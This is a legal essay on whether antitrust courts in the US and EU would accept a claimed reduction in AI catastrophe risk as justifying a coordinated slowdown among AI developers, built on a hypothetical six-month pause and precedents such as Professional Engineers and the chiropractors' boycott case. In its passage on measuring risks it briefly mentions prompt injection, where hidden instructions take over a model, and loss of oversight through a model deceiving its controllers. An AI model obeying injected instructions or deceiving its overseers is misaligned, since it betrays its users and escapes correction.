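# Proving speculative catastrophic risk in competition cases

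## Where does a risk of catastrophe enter a competition case?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what firms may do to escape competition with one another. It covers agreements between rivals, the conduct of dominant firms, and mergers. In many cases the tribunal weighs the harm that an agreement or merger does to competition against the benefits the firms claim for it. Usually the tribunal can check these benefits, such as a lower price or a better product. This becomes much harder when the firms claim to have lowered the chance of a disaster that has never happened and experts disagree about how likely it is.

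In a hypothetical case, four companies that develop most of the world's strongest AI models sign a contract. Each agrees that for six months it will not train a model larger than its current largest or release any new model. The companies keep selling their existing products at prices each sets for itself, and an outside auditor inspects their data centres. The companies say that their safety staff need the time to find out whether people can control the next generation of models, and that without it there is some chance of mass death. Their customers say that they have lost six months of better products. Such a contract is a coordinated slowdown, meaning an agreement between rival AI developers to delay training, developing or releasing models.

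Real events have come close to the example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 leading developers increasingly thought that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In September, subscribers sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

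### The American tests

Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban even a partnership between two people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses that example in its overview of the antitrust laws to explain why the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. A company that violates the section can be fined up to $100 million, an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and anyone harmed by the violation can sue for three times their loss.

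Some agreements are unlawful "per se", meaning whatever their circumstances. In *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018), a case about the terms on which shops accept credit cards, the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a small group of restraints fall under this rule because they always or almost always restrict competition and reduce output. Nearly all of them are "horizontal", meaning that they are agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bid rigging. Under the per se rule the court hears no justification, so a judge who applied it to the slowdown would never consider the evidence of danger, however strong it was.

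Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by examining the market and the restraint's actual effect there. *American Express* sets out three steps. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition and, through it, consumers in the relevant market. The defendant must then show a "procompetitive rationale". If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit. The plaintiffs in that case failed at the first step, so American Express won without having to prove any benefit. The plaintiffs had shown that merchants' fees rose, but not that card transactions, counting merchants and cardholders together, cost more than they would in a competitive market.

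Courts can also take an abbreviated "quick look" at agreements whose harm would be plain to "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" (a 1999 Supreme Court decision, quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). They then skip the detailed study of the market and turn to the defendant's justification.

Which of these the four developers would face depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, analyzes four versions of a pausing scheme that researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If each lab pauses on its own, with no express or implied agreement, there is little for section 1 to prohibit. If a statute orders the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law. A contract between the labs, like the one in the example, runs a considerable risk of per se condemnation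 because it is, on its face, an agreement among rivals to restrict output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would give the labs a somewhat better argument for the rule of reason, although one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work.

The per se label is not certain even for the plain contract, because courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to kinds of arrangements they have little experience with. But the choice of label comes before everything else. An article in Lawfare likewise says that, in designing a pause, the legal difficulty arises before anyone asks what triggers the pause or who lifts it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available but still counts it among the hard antitrust cases.

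### The European test, and mergers

In the European Union the inquiry has two parts. Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". A restriction by object is so plainly harmful that the authority need not measure its effects. The treaty's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which comes close to describing a slowdown.

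Article 101(3) then provides an exemption. Unlike under the American per se rule, any agreement can in principle qualify, even one that restricts competition by object. *EU law of product distribution* stresses that an agreement must meet all four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable. Finally, the firms must not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question, which would be hard for four companies that together make most of the strongest models to meet. None of the conditions mentions safety. The official summary of the European Commission's guidance, EUR-Lex's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101(3) TFEU (formerly Article 81(3) TEC)*, refers to "economic benefits" that outweigh the harm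 to competition. The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 contains a prohibition and an exemption in nearly the same terms.

Section 7 of the US Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The merging firms can raise an efficiency defence by arguing that the merger will save costs or improve products, and that customers will gain more from this than they lose from weaker rivalry. American and European authorities generally expect the firms to show that the gains are verifiable, will be shared with customers, and could not be achieved without the merger. Two AI developers might try this defence, arguing that a merger would end the race between them and let them pool their safety staff. American courts would probably be sceptical, since they have treated even ordinary cost savings with suspicion.

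### Cognizability, burden and standard

People who argue about safety in competition cases often run together three separate matters.

One question is whether a benefit is cognizable, meaning that the law allows the tribunal to count it. This is separate from proof, so the four developers could prove beyond any doubt that their contract will save lives and still lose if the court held that only benefits to competition count. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges may give their athletes, the association argued that it deserved an exception from the ordinary rule of reason because its members served an important noncommercial purpose, education. The Court refused and said that pleas for special treatment belong before Congress. Another difficulty is whose benefit counts, because the American test concerns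 consumers in the relevant market, whereas a catastrophe would kill people who have never paid for an AI model.

The burden of proof is a duty to bring evidence on a point (production) or to convince the tribunal of it (persuasion). In practice it decides who loses when there is too little evidence to settle a point, and there is little evidence about a catastrophe without precedent. Under the American rule of reason, the plaintiff carries the burden on harm, the defendant on the justification, and the plaintiff again on less restrictive alternatives. Article 101 does not assign the burden, but a 2003 EU regulation places it on the firms claiming an exemption, for all four exemption conditions. So if nobody can tell whether a less restrictive arrangement than the slowdown would have worked as well, the four developers win that point in an American court and lose it in a European one.

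The standard of proof is how convinced the tribunal must be. In civil cases, a party must usually prove that a fact is more likely than not; an American criminal prosecution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. This standard is separate from the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose the developers say that their contract cuts the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. They can meet the civil standard by proving that this statement is more likely true than not, even though disaster itself is unlikely on their own figures. A judge who was 60 percent sure of the statement could accept it as a fact and only then ask how much a one-point reduction is worth. Someone would still have to produce evidence that could make a judge that sure.

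### As a justification, or as a theory of harm

So far the danger has appeared in the defendants' safety justification, the claim that a restriction of competition is lawful because it prevents serious danger. An enforcer can also use catastrophic risk in its theory of harm, its account of how conduct or a merger damages competition.

The simplest way to bring a risk of catastrophe into a competition case is through product quality. In *American Express*, the U.S. Supreme Court named decreased quality, along with higher prices and lower output, as direct evidence of harm to competition. If customers care about safety, it is part of a product's quality, and rivals who agree to skip an expensive safety test make the product worse just as they would by agreeing to use cheaper parts. A merger could have a similar effect. One developer might test its models thoroughly and advertise the results,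 so that a competitor has to match that testing to keep its business customers. If the competitor bought that developer, it would no longer face that pressure.

The enforcer still has to tie the danger to competition. The words "may be" in section 7 let a court act on a likely future effect, but that effect must be a loss of competition. Section 7 would not cover a merger that made disaster more likely but left competition as strong as before.

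Both sides in a dispute over a contract can invoke a risk of catastrophe. Huamani reported that the subscribers' lead lawyer in the September lawsuit said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The factual dispute is whether rivalry makes AI more or less dangerous. Felstead argues that commercial pressure pushes labs to sacrifice safety to ship products sooner. The opposing view is that a lab has more reason to be careful when it must answer for its own products and competitors are ready to take its customers than when it can shelter behind a joint promise. Both mechanisms are plausible and can operate at once, so a tribunal would need evidence about the particular firms and restriction.

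### Measured, disputed and unquantifiable risks

How far evidence can settle such a dispute depends on the kind of risk. A measured risk is based on a count. Engineers know how often a type of brake fails because many have failed, or because they tested thousands. With a disputed risk, experts give probabilities, but their figures are far apart because they make different assumptions and have no count to check them against. For some dangers nobody can defend any figure, because the situation is new and no one can list the ways it might turn out. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921, and economists still call the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty" rather than risk.

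Some catastrophic risks from AI are easier to measure than others. Felstead's list of catastrophic risks includes prompt injection, in which someone takes over a model's behaviour by hiding instructions in material it reads. Testers can attack a model a thousand times and count the successes. The list also includes help with biological weapons. Testers can grade a model's answers, but the chance that somebody will use those answers to kill thousands of people is disputed. Loss of human oversight, where a model deceives the people who are supposed to control it, is even harder to measure. Some researchers give a probability for it, and others think no such number can be trusted.

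In court, a measured risk needs only ordinary expert evidence. If the risk is disputed, rival experts will testify, and the judge must choose between them or find a way to use both. If no probability is available, nobody can calculate an expected value (the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up), and which side bears the burden of proof may decide the case by itself. Lawyers will therefore be tempted to present one kind of risk as another, for example by treating the failure rate measured in a thousand prompt-injection tests as if it were a measured chance of mass death.

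### What the evidence has to answer

In every forum, a safety justification that gets as far as the evidence raises the same three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the restriction reduces it, and whether there was a less restrictive way to do so.

The four developers would probably spend most of their effort proving the danger, with test results, incident records and expert testimony about what the next models might do. This evidence supports a risk estimate, a stated probability that a catastrophe will happen by a given date. But a high estimate does little to answer the second question, which concerns the change in risk, or how much of the danger the contract itself removes. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent without the slowdown and 10 percent with it, the contract has no safety benefit. That could easily happen, because a fifth developer outside the contract might use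 the six months to catch up, or the four might come back with more chips and make up the lost time by the end of the year. The scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed at least requires developers to investigate the dangerous capability during the pause and to resume only once they meet set safety thresholds, whereas a fixed six-month term ends even if the danger remains.

Felstead lists several possible alternatives that would restrict competition less: joint safety testing, sharing incident reports and pooling computing power for safety work. None of them requires anyone to stop developing models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models. The developers would reply that shared tests only find problems, and that a lab that finds one will be under pressure to continue if its rivals do. They may be right, and an alternative defeats the justification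 only if it achieves the same benefit. The tribunal therefore needs to know how much danger the slowdown removes and how much joint testing alone would have removed.

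## What must a defendant prove in a US court?

A court will consider the four developers' evidence of danger only if it applies the rule of reason, which courts sometimes do even for blatant restrictions. In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) applied it to colleges' limits on athletes' pay, even though it described those limits as admitted price fixing by competitors with monopoly control of their market. But colleges have an advantage that AI developers lack, because rivals in a sports league must agree on some things to have any games to sell.

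Under the rule of reason, the burden of proof shifts between the parties, so a lack of evidence about a catastrophe hurts the developers at some stages of the case and helps them at others.

### The plaintiff's proof of harm

The plaintiff must first prove harm to competition. In *American Express*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a plaintiff without direct evidence of harm, such as higher prices, can prove it indirectly by showing that the defendants have market power and offering some evidence that the restraint harms competition.

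The plaintiffs in that case won a seven-week trial but lost on appeal, partly because the number of card transactions had grown by 30 percent in five years. The four developers could make a similar argument, since use of their existing models would probably keep growing during the six months. But a court can also compare the market with what it would have been without the restraint. The trial judge in *Alston* found that colleges would have offered athletes more if the rules had let them, and a judge in the slowdown case could find that customers would have had new models without the slowdown.

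The plaintiffs might also be able to prove harm without first defining the market precisely. The Supreme Court had earlier found harm that way in cases about agreements between competitors. In a footnote, it distinguished those cases from that of American Express, which had made its contracts with shops, not competitors. The four developers are competitors that have promised each other in writing to release nothing new, and together they make most of the strongest models. Like the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) in *Alston*, they might not seriously dispute the harm.

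### A claim that competition is dangerous

The developers must then justify the harm. Their most natural argument is that competition pushed them to build models faster than anyone could make them safe. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a court should reject that argument without weighing any evidence for it.

The society had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the customer had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price bidding would tempt engineers to do cheaper and worse design work, which would endanger the public. Despite a huge trial record, the trial judge made no finding on whether competition had ever led to dangerously bad engineering. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the judge should have considered the point.

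The Court held that this was unnecessary. It accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but said that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that this policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". The Court added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the Act. Better evidence would not have helped the society, because the benefit it claimed was not one that a court could consider.

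The society also pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to select engineers without price bidding. The Supreme Court answered that a buyer may reasonably decide not to shop on price, but sellers may not conspire to make that decision for all other buyers. By that reasoning, a single developer could hold back its next model and a worried customer could refuse to buy it, but four developers could not agree to withhold such models from everyone.

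The developers would answer that the stakes are different. The Court assumed in 1978 that competition improves safety because buyers can choose among rival offers. That assumption works for bridges, where a bad engineer loses later customers, but it is much weaker if the first serious failure kills most of the customers. This criticism is fair, but the decision probably still applies to the developers, because the Court said its answer would be the same even if competition occasionally had bad results. The Court reasoned that Congress should decide such things, and that reasoning does not depend on how many people might die.

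In *Alston*, the Supreme Court again relied on the engineers' case when it refused to excuse the NCAA's rules for their social value. Even Michael Carrier and Mark Lemley, law professors who generally want courts to weigh harms and benefits more often, write in *Rule or Reason?* (2025) that only governments, not private parties, can decide that other values override competition.

### Narrower readings

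The *Professional Engineers* opinion still leaves some room for evidence about safety. The Court listed safety, along with quality and durability, among the things that competition improves, so a defendant can argue that its rule improves competition by giving customers a safer product. *The Rule of Reason* (Carrier, 2009) describes a case in which this argument worked, *County of Tuolumne v. Sonora Community Hospital* (2001). A hospital required minimum training for doctors who performed caesarean sections, and family doctors complained that the requirement shut them out. Although the hospital had the whole local market, the federal appeals court for the western states accepted patients' health as a legitimate procompetitive justification.

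The difference between the hospital and the engineers depends partly on how their restrictions are described. Both argued that unrestricted competition would let people do dangerous work. But the hospital set a standard for a service that patients still received, whereas the engineers stopped customers from comparing prices at all. A slowdown looks more like the engineers' restriction, since the developers offer no new models for six months. An agreement that every new model must pass a particular safety test before release would look more like the hospital's standard, provided that customers care about the result.

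The Supreme Court also said that ethical rules may regulate and promote competition, and it left the society free to ask for permission to adopt a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. AI developers might likewise be allowed to agree not to make misleading claims about how safe their models are. In a footnote, the Court noted that lower courts had upheld sellers' safety-related marketing restrictions, as long as these had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or avoiding liability. The footnote is nearly useless to the four developers, because by this stage of the case the plaintiffs have already proved an anticompetitive effect.

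Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but did not want to suggest that every professional rule with an overall anticompetitive effect was unlawful. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* builds on this kind of flexibility. It proposes that a professional body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. To escape the per se rule, such a standard would have to come from a professional body, have no direct effect on prices or output, and correct some market failure, such as clients knowing less about safety than engineers do. The paper claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, and does not predict that the standard would survive it. The four developers would fail the paper's conditions anyway, because they are companies, not a profession, and their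 contract directly limits output.

All these readings favour safety measures that leave firms competing. They give the least help to a justification that works only because competition stops.

### Evidence for the justification

Even if the developers have a cognizable argument, perhaps that the six months will produce models that customers can trust, they must still support it.

The best-known statement of what counts as a justification comes from *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed Microsoft's efforts to protect its Windows monopoly. The court said that a defendant must offer a "nonpretextual" claim that its conduct is "a form of competition on the merits", for instance because it makes the product more efficient or more attractive. A pretext is a reason that a firm gives in court but did not act on. If the developers'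 emails showed that they wanted six months without the expense of training new models, and that someone suggested safety as the explanation only afterwards, the justification would probably fail even if the danger were real.

Two parts of the *Microsoft* decision suggest how much detail a court wants. Microsoft had mixed its web browser's code with that of Windows and stopped users from removing the browser in the ordinary way. It defended this with general claims about the benefits of integration, which it neither specified nor substantiated, and it lost. Microsoft had also made Windows open its own browser in certain situations even when the user had chosen another. It justified this with specific technical reasons, such as Windows features that the rival browser could not support. The plaintiffs did not rebut them, and Microsoft won on that point. A bare statement that coordination lowers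 catastrophic risk would resemble the first defence. The developers would do better to list the tests their staff will run, explain why they cannot run them while larger models are in training, and set out what happens if a model fails.

The defendant must also connect the benefit to the restraint. The NCAA argued in *Alston* that fans like college sport because the players are amateurs, and that limits on pay therefore protect a distinct product. This was plausible, but the NCAA's only economic expert on the question had not studied any standard measure of demand. The expert had instead interviewed people connected with the NCAA and its colleges, whom the NCAA's lawyer had chosen. The athletes' side showed that demand had kept rising while the NCAA allowed new kinds of payment. The trial judge found no direct connection between the rules as a whole and what consumers wanted, and the Supreme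 Court saw no reason to disturb that finding.

In the AI version, the defence expert could easily interview safety researchers at the four companies and report that they are worried. Their worry may be well founded, but it is weak evidence of how much the risk would change.

The same case suggests that courts do not always require much proof. The trial judge thought that banning unlimited payments unrelated to education "may have some effect" on demand, because fans might otherwise stop seeing a difference between college and professional sport. Nobody had measured this effect, but the limits on pay unrelated to education survived the trial, and the athletes did not challenge them again in the Supreme Court. In another case, on the California Dental Association's advertising rules, an appeals court accepted that the rules might help patients by reducing misleading claims. It ruled against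 the FTC, which, as Carrier reports, had "never quantified any increase in price or reduction in output". A defendant can therefore succeed without quantifying the benefit it claims, at least when the harm has not been quantified either.

Whether the defendant has a burden of production or a burden of persuasion determines who loses if nobody can tell whether the slowdown reduces risk. If the developers only have to produce credible evidence that it does, the plaintiffs must then persuade the court that it does not, and they lose if the evidence is inconclusive. The developers lose in that situation if they have the burden of persuasion. Courts have not been careful about the difference. In *Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit wrote that a defendant may "proffer" a justification, which the plaintiff must then rebut, and that the burden of proof "of course rests" on the plaintiff. This suggests that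 the defendant has only a burden of production. But in *Alston*, the Supreme Court wrote of benefits that the NCAA "had proven", which suggests a burden of persuasion. A federal court in Florida went further in the defendant's favor in 2005, when it upheld a rule on horse shows apparently because the plaintiff had failed to disprove its justifications, among them the health and welfare of horses.

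The NCAA's rules harmed athletes, who sell their labour, and supposedly benefited fans, who buy tickets. Some outside groups argued that a court should not weigh harm in one market against benefit in another. The Supreme Court expressed no view because the parties had not disputed the point. Even if courts allow such trade-offs, the developers' argument goes further than the NCAA's, because fans are consumers of the colleges' product, while most of the people the developers say they are protecting are not consumers of theirs.

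### Less restrictive alternatives

If the developers prove a benefit, the burden returns to the plaintiffs to show that a substantially less restrictive arrangement would also achieve it. A plaintiff who proposes no alternative will fail at this step. Virgin Atlantic lost a case about British Airways' discounts to travel agents partly because it had not proposed another programme with the same benefits.

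The Supreme Court said in *Alston* that firms need not use "anything like the least restrictive means", because a skilled lawyer can always imagine a less restrictive alternative. But it upheld a ruling against limits on education-related benefits, such as tutoring and graduate scholarships, because the trial judge had found the limits "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". These benefits would not make a student look like a professional, so the colleges could allow them and still keep any appeal that sport has because it is amateur.

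Carrier and Lemley call this part of the opinion "close to incomprehensible". They argue that if a defendant loses whenever a less restrictive alternative exists, it is in effect required to use the least restrictive one. Courts might avoid this result by reading the word "substantially" strictly, as the Ninth Circuit (the appeals court for California and other western states) has done. In that court, an alternative must be virtually as effective as the restraint and not cost significantly more.

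This standard could help the developers a great deal. The plaintiffs would probably propose joint safety testing, one of the collaborations on Felstead's list, and would have to prove that it removes virtually as much danger as stopping work for six months. The same uncertainty that weakened the developers' justification would make that hard to prove.

Developers can exploit this only up to a point. The Court quoted a leading antitrust treatise for the principle that if a restraint does not promote its objective, abandoning the restraint serves the objective just as well. If developers barely passed the previous step with weak evidence, that evidence may also make abandoning the restraint look like an adequate alternative.

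### Mergers

Merging firms face a harder version of these rules, because they must themselves rule out other ways of achieving the benefits they claim. In *FTC v. H.J. Heinz Co.* (2001), the second and third largest American makers of baby food wanted to merge. They argued that merging would cut costs, combine Heinz's efficient factory with Beech-Nut's better recipes, and let them compete effectively with Gerber, which sold about two thirds of the country's baby food. The trial judge agreed, but the D.C. Circuit reversed. It held that in such a concentrated market the firms needed proof of "extraordinary efficiencies", and that courts must make sure claimed efficiencies are more than speculation and promises. It also asked why Heinz could not have spent money on better recipes of its own. If it could have, the gain would not have been "merger-specific".

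The same court decided *United States v. Anthem* in 2017. Anthem and Cigna, two of the four national health insurers, predicted that their merger would save $2.4 billion in medical costs, mostly because Cigna's customers would get the lower rates Anthem had negotiated with doctors and hospitals. The majority doubted whether the law allows an efficiency defence at all. Even assuming it does, they found that the firms had not shown the savings to be verifiable or specific to the merger.

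Both sets of firms had figures from factories, contracts and past prices. Two AI developers claiming that a merger would make a catastrophe less likely would have no comparable evidence. They would also have to explain why they could not pool their safety staff by contract, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 while remaining rivals. If the four developers in the example have a choice, they would be better off defending a contract than a merger, because the plaintiffs would then have to prove that a less restrictive alternative would work.

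### When harm and benefit both remain

Sometimes the plaintiffs prove harm, the defendants prove a benefit, and nobody can find a better way to achieve that benefit. Whether the court then weighs the harm against the benefit depends on where the case is heard. Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit, or the capital in the case of the D.C. Circuit. Carrier and Lemley find that these courts follow at least three versions of the test.

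| Version of the test | Appeals courts | Separate step for less restrictive alternatives? | Balancing at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | Fifth, Ninth, Tenth | Yes | Yes |
| As stated in *Microsoft* | D.C., Third, Seventh, Eleventh | No | Yes |
| As stated in *American Express* | First, Second, Sixth | Yes | No |

These groups are rough, since several courts have contradicted themselves, and the Fourth Circuit has recently described a general review of all the circumstances without fixed steps. The confusion comes partly from the Supreme Court, which described three steps in *American Express* and *Alston* without saying what happens if the plaintiff fails at the third. Carrier and Lemley point out that neither decision depended on the answer, and that all three authorities cited in *American Express* included a final weighing. They think the Court may have omitted the weighing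 by accident.

Whether the court weighs benefit against harm could decide the case for the four developers. Suppose they prove a very small reduction in risk, the loss to customers is large, and the plaintiffs cannot prove that joint testing would do as well. The developers apparently win if the court does not weigh the two, but they might lose if it does. If they instead prove a large reduction in risk but the plaintiffs identify an alternative that is nearly as good, they can lose before the court compares benefit with harm.

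Even courts that say they balance harms against benefits may do little of it. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), a dispute over Apple's control of iPhone apps, the Ninth Circuit kept the fourth step but treated it as a brief confirmation of the third. It affirmed a trial decision that had stated, without analysis, that the benefits offset the harms. In *Antitrust Balancing*, Hovenkamp considers "balancing" a very poor label for what courts do, and notes that the D.C. Circuit announced a balancing test in *Microsoft* and then decided the case without balancing anything.

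Courts also disagree about who loses if the harm and the benefit are equal. Under *Microsoft*, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit. But in a 2003 case about Visa and MasterCard, the Second Circuit ruled against the card networks because they had failed to show that the benefits outweighed the harm. A court that must weigh a disputed chance of mass death is likely to find the two sides equal, or to be unable to tell whether they are.

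Kaplow, in *Balancing Versus Structured Decision Procedures*, argues that the step-by-step method is inferior to open balancing because it leads to worse final decisions and gives poorer guidance on what information to collect. Catastrophic risk illustrates his concern. An enormous benefit with a small probability looks weak while the court asks only whether the defendant has proved it, and its size doesn't count until the final step, which the court may not reach.

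### How far cases get

A defendant normally cannot present its safety evidence, such as test results and expert testimony, at the start of a case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. The developers could win the motion if, for example, the complaint gave no good reason to think they had agreed on anything.

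The plaintiffs could next attack the safety justification at summary judgment, after the parties have exchanged documents and expert reports. A judge grants summary judgment if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The plaintiffs could cite *Professional Engineers* or argue that the developers have no real evidence that the slowdown reduces risk. To survive, the developers would need only evidence that a reasonable person could accept. Disagreement among qualified experts is often enough, so the lack of consensus about AI risk would help them reach a trial. At trial they would have to persuade the judge or jury, and the same disagreement would make that harder. A jury could decide a suit for damages. In *Alston*, where the athletes sought a court order changing the rules, a judge decided alone after ten days of evidence.

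Few cases get that far. In *The Real Rule of Reason*, Carrier (1999) tallied how federal courts finally decided rule-of-reason cases, and he has since extended the tally.

| Period | Final decisions | Plaintiff failed to prove harm | Court balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 (4%) |
| 1999–2009 | 222 | 215 (97%) | 5 (2%) |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | about 178 (99%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| All | 897 | 809 (90%) | 26 (3%) |

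The figure of 178 was calculated by subtraction from the published total and could be off by one or two. Carrier and Lemley's footnotes show that 90 percent of cases in the whole modern era ended at the first step. At one point their text gives 97 percent for the whole era, but that figure covers only 1999 to 2009.

Defendants won 221 of the 222 cases in the 2009 study, but that figure understates how often plaintiffs get something. Carrier counted only final judgments, nearly all of which were dismissals or summary judgments. The count leaves out cases in which a plaintiff defeated a motion for summary judgment and then settled for a large sum. It also leaves out cases that courts decided under the per se rule and any weighing that juries did in private.

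They also mostly cover weaker cases than the one against the four developers. Of the 215 plaintiffs who failed to prove harm, 98 lost wholly or partly because the defendant lacked market power, which is not a ground the four developers can expect to win on.

If the plaintiffs prove harm, the developers will be relying on balancing, which courts have rarely done. Courts made 26 balancing decisions in about 44 years, and Carrier found that those in the second period were usually cursory. Defendants won four of the five decisions in that period, which is encouraging, but five cases are too few to predict from. They concerned dentists' advertisements, caesarean sections, a gas pipeline, estate agents and credit cards. No judge in these cases had to put a value on a disaster that had never happened. A defence that depends on such a valuation would need a circuit that still balances and a judge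 willing to make the valuation with almost no precedent. The developers would be safer trying to win before the balancing stage, with a narrow claim about the safety of their product and specific evidence that the six months improve it.

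## How have US courts treated dangers that were feared but not shown?

American courts rarely weigh a safety benefit against a loss of competition, but they have sometimes looked closely at whether the danger was real. Health professionals lost three disputes in which they said they had restricted competition to protect patients, while Apple won one in which it said it was protecting iPhone owners. Nobody in these cases feared a catastrophe, but each defendant relied on harm it could not fully demonstrate, as four AI developers defending a slowdown would.

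### X-rays for dental insurers

In the 1970s, dental insurers tried to control costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. They asked dentists to send patients' x-rays with claims so they could judge what was adequate. The Indiana Dental Association, to which about 85 percent of the state's practising dentists belonged, organised a pledge to refuse, but lost enthusiasm because it feared antitrust liability. In 1976 a smaller group, the Indiana Federation of Dentists, took over the campaign with a "work rule" that forbade its members to send x-rays to insurers. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. The FTC ordered the Federation to stop, an appeals court threw out the order, and the Supreme Court took the case.

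The Federation said an x-ray alone is not enough for a diagnosis. An insurer that relied on one might refuse to pay for treatment the patient needed, and the patient might then go without it. The dentists were willing to let insurers visit their offices and examine everything there, but this cost far more than looking at an x-ray.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), Justice White wrote for a unanimous Court that the argument failed both legally and factually. The Federation claimed that customers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they wanted, and antitrust law does not accept that as a reason to withhold it. The engineers had lost for the same legal reason in 1978. White also doubted that insurers would sacrifice patients' health to save money, since they compete for the business of employers and unions who want adequate coverage.

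The Court also considered the evidence, though it did not need to. The FTC had found no evidence that an insurer's decision had ever harmed a patient or been medically wrong. The evidence on the point was apparently all expert opinion. The Federation's experts said that x-rays are generally not enough for a diagnosis, and the FTC's experts said that they can help in assessing many dental complaints. Both statements could be true, and neither shows how often patients lose treatment they need. The Court held that on this evidence the FTC was "amply justified" in finding the danger unproved.

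The holding is limited, because a court reviewing the FTC had to accept any finding of fact that a reasonable mind could reach. The justices did not decide that the x-ray policy was harmless. But if a defendant's only evidence is experts who say the danger is plausible, and the other side has experts who disagree, the defendant can evidently lose even if nobody refutes its theory.

The Federation also had a good chance to find better evidence. In states where dentists had not organised a refusal, insurers had little difficulty getting x-rays. If using x-rays to review claims led to bad care, some patients in those states should have suffered from it, but the Federation did not point to any. The lack of victims was therefore informative. It would be much less informative about a catastrophe caused by an AI model that no one has built, because the model could not yet have harmed anyone.

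The insurers also did not let their clerks reject a claim after looking at an x-ray. The clerks could only pass it to a licensed dentist who worked for the insurer and could ask for more information. A patient could be harmed only if that dentist made a mistake too.

A footnote in the opinion quotes a 1974 speech by a dental association official who later helped found the Federation. He told dentists that they were fighting "an economic war" and that "the name of the game is money". The result didn't depend on this speech, but it probably weakened the claim that the dentists were acting for their patients.

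White left open whether concern for patients might justify such a restriction "under some circumstances." Three years earlier, an appeals court had described circumstances in which it could.

### The boycott of chiropractors

Chiropractors treat back pain and other complaints, mainly by manipulating the spine. In the 1960s the leaders of the American Medical Association (AMA), which represented about half of the country's doctors, considered chiropractic dangerous quackery. In 1963 the AMA set up a Committee on Quackery, which later described its main mission as containing and ultimately eliminating chiropractic.

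The AMA relied mainly on Principle 3 of its own ethical rules, which barred doctors from associating professionally with anyone whose methods lacked a scientific basis. In 1966 the AMA declared chiropractic an "unscientific cult", which brought it under the rule. Doctors could no longer ethically refer patients to chiropractors, accept patients from them, teach them or provide x-rays for them. Hospitals that let chiropractors use their facilities risked losing their accreditation.

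Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued the American Medical Association in 1976. The first trial lasted eight weeks and turned into a fight over whether chiropractic works and which profession was greedier. The jury found for the doctors. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered a new trial. Judge James Doyle wrote for the court that the jury had not been told clearly whether the doctors' reasons mattered.

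Doyle thought the jury could have found any of three motives. The doctors might have wanted more money, wanted to protect the public at large, or been unwilling to risk their own patients' health by sharing care with people who they thought did not respect scientific method. Concern for the public at large, "however genuine and well-informed", did not excuse a boycott. The doctors could take that concern to the legislatures that decided whether to license chiropractors.

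Doyle treated the doctors' concern for their own patients differently. A doctor is responsible for the care of each patient he or she accepts, and a single doctor who distrusts chiropractors may refuse to work with one. Doyle thought the law should leave some room for a profession to encourage the same attitude among its members. He relied on the engineers' case, where Justice Blackmun had asked for this kind of flexibility in a separate opinion, and he openly allowed the jury to consider a value other than competition. But he imposed a "heavy burden" on the doctors. If the chiropractors proved that the boycott restricted competition, the doctors had to prove all four parts of what became known as the patient care defence.

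| What the AMA had to prove | Finding at the second trial |
|---|---|
| It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of doctors' own patients | Proved |
| This concern was objectively reasonable | Not proved |
| This concern was the dominant motive for Principle 3 and for the conduct that carried it out | Proved |
| Nothing less restrictive of competition could have adequately met the concern | Not proved |

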